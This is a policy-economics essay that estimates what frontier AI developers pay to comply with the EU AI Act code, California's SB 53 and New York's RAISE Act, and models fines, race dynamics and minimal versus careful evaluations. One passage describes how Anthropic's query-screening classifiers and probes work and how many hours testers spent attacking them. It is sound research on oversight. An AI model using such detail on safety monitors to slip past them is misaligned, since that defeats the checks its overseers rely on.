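*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) distinguishes the administrative cost of producing paperwork from the substantive cost of changing a product to meet a standard. It also counts opportunity costs, or what a company could have earned by using the same people and money for something else. Substantive costs can be large. The paper reports that quality requirements account for an estimated 41% of the cost of steel in nuclear plants.

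### Paperwork

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) itemises the costs for a single model under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, not the final law or the code. The Future Society is a think tank that wanted stricter rules than EU negotiators were then considering. Its analysis budgets €360,000 per model for technical documents and a quality management system, a company's procedures for checking its own work. The estimate is based on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the documents for a high-risk AI system at €20,000 to €30,000 and the quality system at about €330,000. A company sets up most of its quality system once, so charging the full amount to every model overstates the cost of later releases.

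*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with New York's RAISE Act in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of the bill at the American Enterprise Institute, got these figures by asking language models to read it, not by timing the work at a real company. The draft required third-party audits, which the final version omits, so the estimate is probably too high for New York's law and for the similar SB 53.

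The cost of those hours depends on who does the work. Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), gives an hourly wage of $100.61 for lawyers and a market rate of $395 for one kind of software engineer. At those rates, the first year would cost about $108,000 to $1.1 million.

The US Commerce Department also estimated hours for a rule it proposed in 2024, which would have required companies to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results (Federal Register, 2024). The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, which Rinehart converts to 333 hours each. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Trade groups called the department's estimate far too low. It also covered only reporting, and running the tests takes much longer.

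Some larger figures concern other kinds of AI and are not a good guide to frontier models. Germany's statistical office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of system and up to 17% of total expense. For example, 17% of a $100 million training run would be $17 million, about twice the highest one-off total estimated below.

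### Evaluations and uplift studies

The Future Society assumed that compliance would require five extra staff: three in operations and law, and two researchers who test models by attacking them. It used San Francisco salaries, including €424,906 a year for each researcher, the highest it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold, the resulting estimate is a little over five months of work, costing €644,042.

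That figure excludes testing that developers already did, so it doesn't cover the full cost. Suppose a developer assigns four people to each of the EU code's four named risks and pays all 16 the researcher's salary. Their pay would come to about €0.5 million for the 20 business days that the code gives as an example, or €3.4 million for six months.

Building a new cyber range adds to this cost. AISI's hardest range took five months to build, and five engineers on the same salary would cost about €0.9 million over that time. The 12 runs on it described earlier cost only about $2,000 in model usage.

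A laboratory trial like the one described earlier, with 153 novices over eight weeks, would cost much more than a question set. Paying the novices $25 an hour for 20 hours a week would cost about $0.6 million, and paying them $50 an hour for full-time work would cost about $2.4 million. Those totals leave out the laboratory, the materials and the scientists who design and supervise the trial.

The Future Society budgeted €410,201 for outside evaluators to test a model trained with 10^26 operations, including a second evaluation in case the model failed the first. It based this estimate on expert input and costs in comparably regulated industries, because academics and non-profits did most of this work at the time and their fees were a poor guide to market prices. The code's requirements for independence and deep access could push the actual cost above the estimate, especially if a developer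 needs a different specialist for each risk.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), O'Keefe mentioned $1 million as the cost of a single model evaluation, but said he was making up the numbers.

AI may lower some compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, both expect AI systems to run automated evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor for incidents. Automation can't replace human testers where a rule requires them or shorten a fixed waiting period. It would reduce the hours spent on the documents and question sets described above, but would do much less to reduce the cost of a laboratory trial.

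They propose that some laws take effect only once compliance is cheap. In their example, a rule on models that help people engineer pathogens would take effect once an automated tool could identify such models for $10,000 or less each, with error rates of 1% or less. This would protect smaller companies from high costs, but they acknowledge that dangerous models might be developed before such a tool exists.

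### Safeguards that run on every query

Anthropic has published measurements of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with CBRN weapons.

The original version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It also raised the share of conversations the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

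*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper design. A "probe" checks every exchange with a simple calculation on signals the main model has already produced, which adds almost nothing to the running cost. If the exchange looks suspicious, a separate classifier also examines it, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5% to the separate classifier.

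The system flagged 0.05% of requests in that trial, or one in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrongful refusals was at most 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A biotechnology company could therefore have far more than one request in 2,000 blocked, while a law firm might have almost none blocked.

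The new design uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added 23.7% to the cost of answering users, the new one adds about 0.8%. The 0.8% figure is an inference, because the older system in the comparison may have differed from the one that Anthropic measured in 2025. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer users, the original classifiers would cost $237 million and the new ones about $8 million. The developer would save far more through better engineering than it spends on paperwork.

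Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires this kind of filter, and Anthropic published the first version before either applied. But under the code, a developer that relies on a filter to justify a release must test it against attacks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours attacking their final system. At $148 an hour, the contract rate Rinehart gives for cybersecurity consultants, those hours would cost about $257,000, excluding any prizes for successful attacks.

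### Security and delay

The cost of security is hard to separate from what a developer would spend anyway. A company that has spent $100 million training a model already has a strong commercial reason to stop a competitor from stealing it. The code requires protection against attackers with budgets of up to €1 million, but keeping them out could cost much more.

The cost of delay depends on how much of the testing can overlap with other work. If the developer can test a nearly final model while preparing for launch, 20 business days of evaluation may cause no delay. If it has to wait, it loses up to four weeks of sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, which could cost more than everything else combined.

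### The bill for one release

The table covers a flagship model trained with more than 10^26 operations by a developer that follows both the EU code and SB 53. It converts euros to dollars at one to one, which is close enough for figures this rough.

| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, legal work and quality system | $0.5–1.5 million | Inferred from the EU estimate and Rinehart's hours |
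| Evaluation staff | $0.5–3.4 million | Inferred from published salaries and an assumed team of 16 |
| New cyber range | $0–0.9 million | Inferred, with nothing to pay if an old range still works |
| Human-uplift study | $0–2.4 million | Inferred, participants' pay only |
| Outside evaluators | $0.4 million | Published, for the 2023 draft of the AI Act |
| Attacks on the safeguards | $0.3 million | Inferred from published hours |
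| **One-off total** | **$1.7–8.9 million** | Inferred |
| Filters on every query | About 0.8% of the computing used to answer users | Inferred from two published measurements |
| Computing for evaluations | Unknown, though one set of cyber runs costs about $2,000 | Partly published |
| Security | Unknown | |
| Delay to launch | Up to 20 business days, value unknown | Inferred from the EU code |

The one-off total would be about 2% to 9% of the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations, which O'Keefe and Frazier report was roughly $100 million in 2023. It would be less than 0.5% of the investment needed for such a model, which The Future Society put at almost €2 billion. The Future Society's figure is much higher mainly because it includes chips and other hardware, which a developer can use again for later models.

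The same choice affects The Future Society's main finding, that compliance would add only 0.07% to the investment in a model of this size. Dividing the €1.4 million compliance cost by the $100 million training cost instead gives about 1.4%, which is 20 times as high but still modest.

Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford the work. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026. If it released six flagship models a year and spent $8.9 million on this work for each, the total would be about $53 million, or 0.4% of that revenue.

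### How much of the cost the law adds

A law adds only the spending that a developer would not have chosen anyway. The Future Society's estimate of €1.4 million covers only this added cost, because it excludes testing that companies already did. Paperwork for the American laws might add another $0.1 million to $1.1 million. For a careful developer whose total spending is about $8.9 million, the rules would therefore account for about $1.5 million to $2.5 million, less than a third. For a developer that used to do almost no testing, nearly all the spending would be new.

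Supporters of these laws have cited their low added cost as an advantage. Rinehart quotes the RAISE Act's author, Alex Bores, as writing that it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. But a law that costs little because companies already do the work leads to little new testing, and its main benefit is to stop them from doing less later.

That benefit doesn't show up in a company's accounts. Suppose a developer ran a $2.4 million uplift study last year and would have dropped it this year to keep up with a competitor. If the law makes the developer repeat the study, it has added $2.4 million of testing even though the developer's spending hasn't changed.

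SB 53 leaves out several of the more expensive duties in SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen's list of omitted duties includes safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

The official fiscal analysis of SB 53 (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2025) estimates only the state's costs, not what developers would pay. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million of taxpayers' money in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The analysis covered a July 2025 version of the bill, which included audits from 2030 and gave the Attorney General more work than the final law does.

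Closer supervision would cost much more. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing frontier AI companies would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. The Justice Department expected to spend $2 million a year on supervising the whole industry, which is near the bottom of the range for what one developer might spend on one release. Eight staff could read companies' reports and investigate a few complaints, but they could not repeat many of the tests.

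### Whether the rules burden small firms

Small companies generally find regulation harder to afford. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier pointed out that the largest technology companies have whole compliance teams, while a start-up may have no lawyer at all. He said that hiring an outside firm to update a privacy policy can cost a start-up about $5,000, when its total spending is around $55,000 a month.

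The American frontier laws mostly avoid this problem because very few small companies are subject to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, so a start-up that sells a legal assistant based on Claude has no duties under it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how New York also replaced a test based on computing with California's $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties. Even at $8.9 million, the release in the table would cost a company just above that limit about 1.8% of its annual revenue, and most of that spending would result from the EU code or the company's own choices.

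Under SB 53, a company with revenue of $500 million or less still has the lighter duties described earlier if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but for now any company that can afford that much computing can probably afford the legal help it needs to comply. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 similarly called that bill's requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so smaller companies will reach its threshold as computing gets cheaper, but they will have only the lighter duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

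The objection is more convincing in Europe. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the duties for systemic-risk models apply whatever the company's revenue. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023, then 10^25 cost about $10 million. The Future Society's method puts the added compliance cost for a model of that size at nearly €1 million, or about 10% of the training bill. It reported only 0.42%, again because it divided by the cost of buying all the hardware. A start-up that rents its computing doesn't buy the hardware, so 10% is closer to what it would pay.

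O'Keefe and Frazier similarly note that a large company could afford uplift evaluations by human experts, but a smaller one might find them prohibitively expensive. A start-up well behind the frontier could save a lot of money by using the exceptions in the EU rules described earlier, though it would first have to pay lawyers and engineers to show that it qualified.

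## Expected penalties compared with the gains from moving fast

A fine big enough to cover the cost of an evaluation may still be too small to make a developer wait for the results, because delay can cost the developer more than the testing.

### Becker's condition

To weigh a penalty against the gain from breaking a rule, economists usually use a method from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and resources. He meant this to cover white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and burglary. In his account, offenders have different costs and benefits from other people but need not have unusual motives.

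A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if:

p × F > G

- **p** is the probability that the company will have to pay if it breaks the rule. A regulator must notice the breach, prove it and decide to impose a fine. If it notices 40% of breaches, proves half of those and fines half of the companies it has a case against, p is 10%.
- **F** is the size of the fine, so p × F is the expected penalty.
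- **G** is the company's gain from the breach. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race between AI developers, assumes that safety has a direct cost and also slows a developer down. G therefore includes both the money saved on testing and the value of launching sooner.

In this formula, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the probability matters more, though he knew of no prominent theory explaining why. AI regulators have a practical reason to focus on the probability, because legislators have already capped the fines. Once a regulator is imposing the maximum, it can deter more breaches only by catching more of them, which takes staff.

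In the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of sanction. In an earlier example, a testing programme reduced society's expected losses by $500 million. If a developer that skipped the programme had a 10% chance of being fined, the fine under this rule would be $5 billion.

Polinsky and Shavell also explain that if a company is fined for a dangerous act, such as skipping a test, instead of for the harm that follows, the fine only has to reflect the expected harm. This is much smaller than the actual harm of a disaster, so a developer that could never pay $1 trillion in damages might well be able to pay a $5 billion fine.

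### A developer with $50 billion in revenue

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. That is realistic for a leading company, since Anthropic was on course for $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals less than eleven minutes of this developer's revenue. The AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days of revenue. With a 10% chance of that fine, the expected penalty is $150 million, or about one day of revenue.

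These comparisons overstate the cost of delay. Customers keep paying for the developer's existing models, and some who would have bought the new model on the first day will buy it later. The developer also cares about profit more than revenue. Suppose the new model would add 20% to daily revenue, the developer would eventually recover half of any sales it missed, and it would have kept 40% of the rest as profit. Each day of delay would then cost it about $5.5 million, not $137 million.

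The table uses that invented but plausible figure, and ignores the much smaller cost of the test itself.

| Delay the developer avoids | Value to the developer | Chance of the maximum EU fine that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $38 million | 2.6% |
| 4 weeks | $153 million | 10% |
| 6 weeks | $230 million | 15% |
| 12 weeks | $460 million | 31% |

A 10% chance of the maximum fine would almost exactly balance a four-week delay, which is roughly the 20 business days that the EU code gives as an example for most evaluations. With a 1% chance, the expected fine would be $15 million, enough to outweigh less than three days of delay. With a 50% chance, it would be $750 million, enough to outweigh about 19 weeks. California's $1 million penalty would outweigh less than five hours of delay, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

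The EU figures depend on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, the fine would be slightly smaller than the gain from launching four weeks early, even if the developer were certain to be fined. Delay also reduces the real cost of a fine. If the developer paid $1.5 billion three years after the launch and could earn 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would be equivalent to paying about $1.1 billion at launch.

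The result changes if the developer can run its tests while it prepares for launch. Skipping them then saves only the cost of testing, at most $8.9 million in the earlier estimate for one release. Even a 1% chance of the maximum EU fine would outweigh that saving. A regulator could therefore get much more compliance by helping developers test earlier, for instance by agreeing on testing methods before a model is ready.

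Mistakes by the regulator weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose it investigates one developer in ten, wrongly clears 20% of those that broke the rule and wrongly fines 10% of those that followed it. A developer then expects to pay $120 million if it breaks the rule and $15 million if it follows it, so its incentive to comply is only the $105 million difference. Such mistakes are likely under a standard like "state-of-the-art", which experts can honestly interpret in different ways. But Polinsky and Shavell note that fear of a wrongful finding can also make companies take more precautions than they need to.

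### Sanctions other than fines

A developer risks more than a fine. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, a court can order changes like those California wants from OpenAI, and the developer also has to pay its lawyers and may lose customers. The left side of Becker's condition should include all of these, each multiplied by its probability.

In the next table, the developer skips a four-week evaluation. It gains $153 million from launching early and saves up to $8.9 million on testing, for a total of about $162 million. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the developer makes 20% of its sales in the EU, that a withdrawal stops all of those sales, and that 40% of the lost revenue would have been profit.

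| What could happen | Cost | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion | 10% | $150 million |
| The Commission takes the model off the EU market for 90 days | $986 million | 5% | $49 million |
| One SB 53 penalty | $1 million | 10% | $0.1 million |
| An American court order holds up the next model for four weeks | $153 million | 10% | $15 million |
| Legal defence | $20 million | 30% | $6 million |
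| 1% of customers leave for a year | $200 million | 10% | $20 million |
| **Total** | | | **About $240 million** |

If the developer counted only the expected EU fine, it would skip the evaluation, because the fine is slightly less than the $162 million gain. If it counted everything in the table, it would run the evaluation. Without the EU fine and the withdrawal, the total falls to about $41 million, and the developer would again skip the evaluation. SB 53's penalty contributes only $100,000 of the $41 million.

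The cost of a market restriction has no cap, because the developer loses more money every day until it satisfies the regulator. A developer also pays legal costs even if it wins. But a company that followed the rules can face an investigation too, so only the extra legal cost of breaking them counts toward the expected penalty.

Reputational damage is the hardest penalty to estimate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a severe case. Two companies divide a market in proportion to their speed, but if the public finds out that one of them has ignored safety, nobody adopts its product. If the unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival, it gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the direct cost of safety, a one-in-six chance of exposure would cancel that advantage.

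Real customers are unlikely to react so strongly. Many have built software around one developer's models, and they may not care about a skipped biology test that has no effect on their own work. Prospective employees may care more. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a stake in this account, but competition for researchers is a believable reason for a developer to want a good reputation.

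### How a race changes the sum

The developer might lose its lead by waiting, as well as some sales. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and extends their model.

Each company in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The company with the highest score wins the race, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a company. A rival's win without a disaster is worth 1 minus an amount called "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

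Suppose the leader's capability is 1.0, its rival's is 0.8, both companies know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.5. The rival can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.25 (a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, times 0.5), so the rival cuts safety and wins.

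To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.6. The rival could then win only with a safety level below 0.2. Letting the leader win is now worth 0.2 to the rival, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The race settles there, with a 60% chance of disaster.

When both companies know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead in the example shrank from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. Close competition is therefore dangerous in this model, even though a disaster would hurt both companies.

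The model probably exaggerates the pressure on today's developers because it has a single race with one winner. Real developers release several models a year, so a company that falls behind can recover within months. But they do respond to each other. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes how OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously.

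Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, and that its explanation was partly about what would happen if one developer paused alone.

OpenAI came close to doing that in August. After the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, the company paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its newest models for two weeks and suspended its largest training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

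A race can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose that waiting four weeks adds a 10% chance that the developer will lose a lead worth $5 billion in future profit. That adds $500 million to the expected gain from skipping the evaluation, for a total of about $662 million, compared with an expected cost of $240 million for all the sanctions together. The maximum EU fine would deter the developer by itself only if the probability of the fine exceeded 44%.

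### When every rival has to wait

A rule that delays every serious competitor by the same four weeks removes most of the $500 million, because nobody falls behind. The gain from skipping the evaluation drops back to about $162 million, and the sanctions outweigh it again without any increase in fines. But this works only if each developer believes that its rivals will comply too. If the regulator watches one company closely and ignores the others, the company that complies is worse off.

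Researchers have studied how much a company's decision depends on its rival's. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round, and the unsafe choice moves a company 1.5 times as far. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game and reports that the race lasts nine rounds on average. At the end, a company that chose unsafe development may lose everything it has earned. The risk grows with the number of unsafe choices, up to a set maximum.

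If both companies always develop safely, each earns 59 points on average. A company that switched to always developing unsafely would earn 121.6 points if it escaped the loss, so switching raises its average score unless the maximum risk is at least 51.5%. If both always develop unsafely and escape the loss, each earns 68 points. A company that switched to always developing safely would earn 5.4, so switching would help it only if the maximum risk exceeded 92.1%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each company does best by making the same choice as the other. These figures leave out more complicated strategies, such as developing safely until a rival stops doing so.

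No AI law exposes a developer to anything close to a 51.5% chance of losing everything, so a regulator couldn't rely on penalties alone to make companies develop safely in a race like this one. But accidents also put a developer's own business at risk. If that risk is already in the middle range, a common rule could move both companies from unsafe to safe development, mainly by convincing each that the other will comply.

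*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with two companies that can choose any speed from a complete pause to an all-out race. When the danger is moderate, either racing or slowing down together can be stable. Slowing down together is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster or the companies are more patient. But racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself, so paying for more safety research would not necessarily end a race.

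*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a November 2026 essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity (a score for how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to exceed the limits until they understood their models better, and would agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims.

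A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If no one checks compliance or punishes violations, the expected penalty is zero, and each company still gains by exceeding the limit while the others keep to it.

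On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a law requiring "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or outside organisations that they license (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Mandatory testing would make a breach more likely to be discovered. Unlike a capped fine, a developer's losses from a blocked model would grow each day.

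A company may accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Under one of his proposals, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company calls its wait experimental, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

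Some critics don't trust the companies to design these rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown. Delaying every company could help the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits, but it doesn't weaken the case for applying them to every company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just occasional decisions to slow down.

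### Why companies often comply when fines are small

Companies often obey laws even when the expected fine is tiny, unlike the company in Becker's condition, which treats a fine as a price. Their lawyers usually advise them to comply without calculating the odds of getting caught, and managers may not want to risk their careers for a faster launch. A company that deals with the same regulator for years also has reason to avoid a reputation for cheating.

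Developers sometimes accept large costs that no law requires. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, delaying a launch by six weeks would cost about $230 million, more than the $150 million expected fine in the example.

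Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved the price. Anthropic also chose the delay itself, and could shorten the next one if a rival pulled ahead.

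Data protection law provides some evidence of how ordinary companies respond to the threat of penalties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, but regulators did not impose a large fine on a major technology company under it until January 2019, when France fined Google €50 million. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by about 15% shortly after the law took effect, so many companies evidently changed their behaviour before seeing such a fine. But the number of suppliers had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, which suggests that early compliance can fade if enforcement is slow.

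Damage to a company's reputation can cost it far more than a fine. In a 2008 study of 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that lost reputation cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties combined. At the same ratio, a developer fined $1 million for skipping a test would lose another $7.5 million through damage to its reputation, but the $8.5 million total would equal only about a day and a half of delay at $5.5 million a day.

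The ratio may be much lower for AI than for false accounts, which give investors a direct reason to stop trusting the company. Karpoff and other colleagues found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much in share value as they paid in legal penalties, so they lost little or nothing through reputation. Pollution mostly harms neighbours rather than customers. A pathogen's victims would also mostly not be the AI developer's customers, but a business whose database an AI agent has deleted can cancel its contract.

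## Where compliance stops at paperwork

A developer that decides to obey the law still has to decide how thoroughly to test its model. It can choose a test that the model will almost certainly pass, make little effort to find out what the model can do, or get the results too late to use them. In each case it can still produce a document, and an official who receives many of these may struggle to tell which ones are based on good testing.

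### The same biology test, done badly and done well

The developer with 200 biology questions, described earlier, chose a poor test, but a good test can also produce a useless result. Suppose another developer has to assess its new model under the EU code and has had specialists write 300 difficult questions about laboratory problems in virology.

If a developer wants to do as little as possible, it assigns the testing to two engineers the day before launch. They test the version that customers will use, with its refusal training and filters in place, and give it one attempt at each of 300 virology questions, without tools. The model refuses 120 questions, which the engineers mark as wrong, and correctly answers 108 of the other 180, so it scores 36%. The company has read that experts average 40% on a different set of virology questions, so it reports that the model "does not provide expert-level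 assistance".

A developer that wanted to know the answer would start testing five weeks before launch and put virologists on the team. It would test a nearly final version without safeguards and give the model search tools and several attempts at each question. Suppose the model now scores 70%, while 12 paid specialists average 45% on the same questions. The company had decided in advance to strengthen the safeguards and run a laboratory trial with novices if the model beat the specialists, so it does both.

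| | Minimal version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | The one on sale, with refusals marked as wrong | A nearly final one without safeguards, with a check on the final one |
| Effort to draw out its abilities | One attempt, no tools | Several attempts, search tools |
| Human comparison | A published average for other questions | 12 specialists on the same questions |
| Threshold | "Expert-level assistance", undefined | The specialists' average, fixed beforehand |
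| Timing | The day before launch | Five weeks before launch |
| What the company reports | One sentence | Scores, refusals, method and what it did next |
| Score | 36% | 70% |

Refusals account for most of the gap. In the first run, the model was right on 60% of the questions it answered. If it could have done equally well on those it refused, removing the safeguards would have raised its score from 36% to about 60%. Tools and extra attempts account for the other ten points. OpenAI similarly warns in its guidance on outside evaluations that the software that handles a model's tools and keeps track of its work can change key aspects of its performance.

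The EU code prohibits most of these shortcuts, but someone has to notice them. In the minimal version, 40% of the model's responses were refusals, so the AI Office's five random samples would have about a 92% chance of including one. An alert reviewer could then ask how the developer had scored it. But if a software bug had spoiled 5% of the answers, five samples would miss it 77% of the time. California's officials might see only the sentence about expert-level assistance.

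Better reporting standards would help. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations that starts with chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows STREAM explains, among other things, which threat a test relates to, how it drew out the model's abilities, how humans performed and how it interpreted the result. The developer in the minimal version could hardly follow it honestly without admitting that it had scored refusals as wrong answers. But STREAM is voluntary, and a developer with something to hide is the least likely to use it.

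### How developers score when outsiders grade them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the broadest recent ratings. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

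Mistral came last even though it has signed the whole EU code. It may still be complying, because the code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office but not always to publish them. A customer therefore can't learn much about a company's testing from its signature.

The index has a separate grade for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations, efforts to draw out a model's abilities, and outside testing. No company got more than a C+. None of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helped people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after it had used the model widely internally for a while. The testers' findings could still affect the public release, but came too late to prevent harm during that internal use.

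Reviewers also found that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. xAI had some thresholds but no procedure linking them to its release decisions, so a model could cross one without consequence.

The reviewers who gave these grades relied mostly on what companies disclosed, so they couldn't always distinguish a company that tests badly from one that discloses little. They also chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

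SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the written frameworks, using 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. In the March 2026 version of SaferAI's study, the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Cohere's score may partly reflect a different purpose, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Cohere's framework as emphasising risks in particular fields rather than focusing solely on catastrophes.

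SaferAI's researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best practices already in other companies' frameworks. A typical developer could therefore nearly triple its score using ideas its competitors have published, so not knowing what to write isn't the main obstacle. Whether its testing also improved would depend on whether it kept those commitments.

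Comparisons with the EU code are scarcer and older. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the safety measures in the code's third draft, without assessing compliance. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) concluded that companies' practices fell below the code's standard, with gaps in independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. The findings are compatible because several companies can each promise part of what the code calls for without any of them doing all of it. Both came before the AI Office could fine anyone, so neither shows how well companies comply now.

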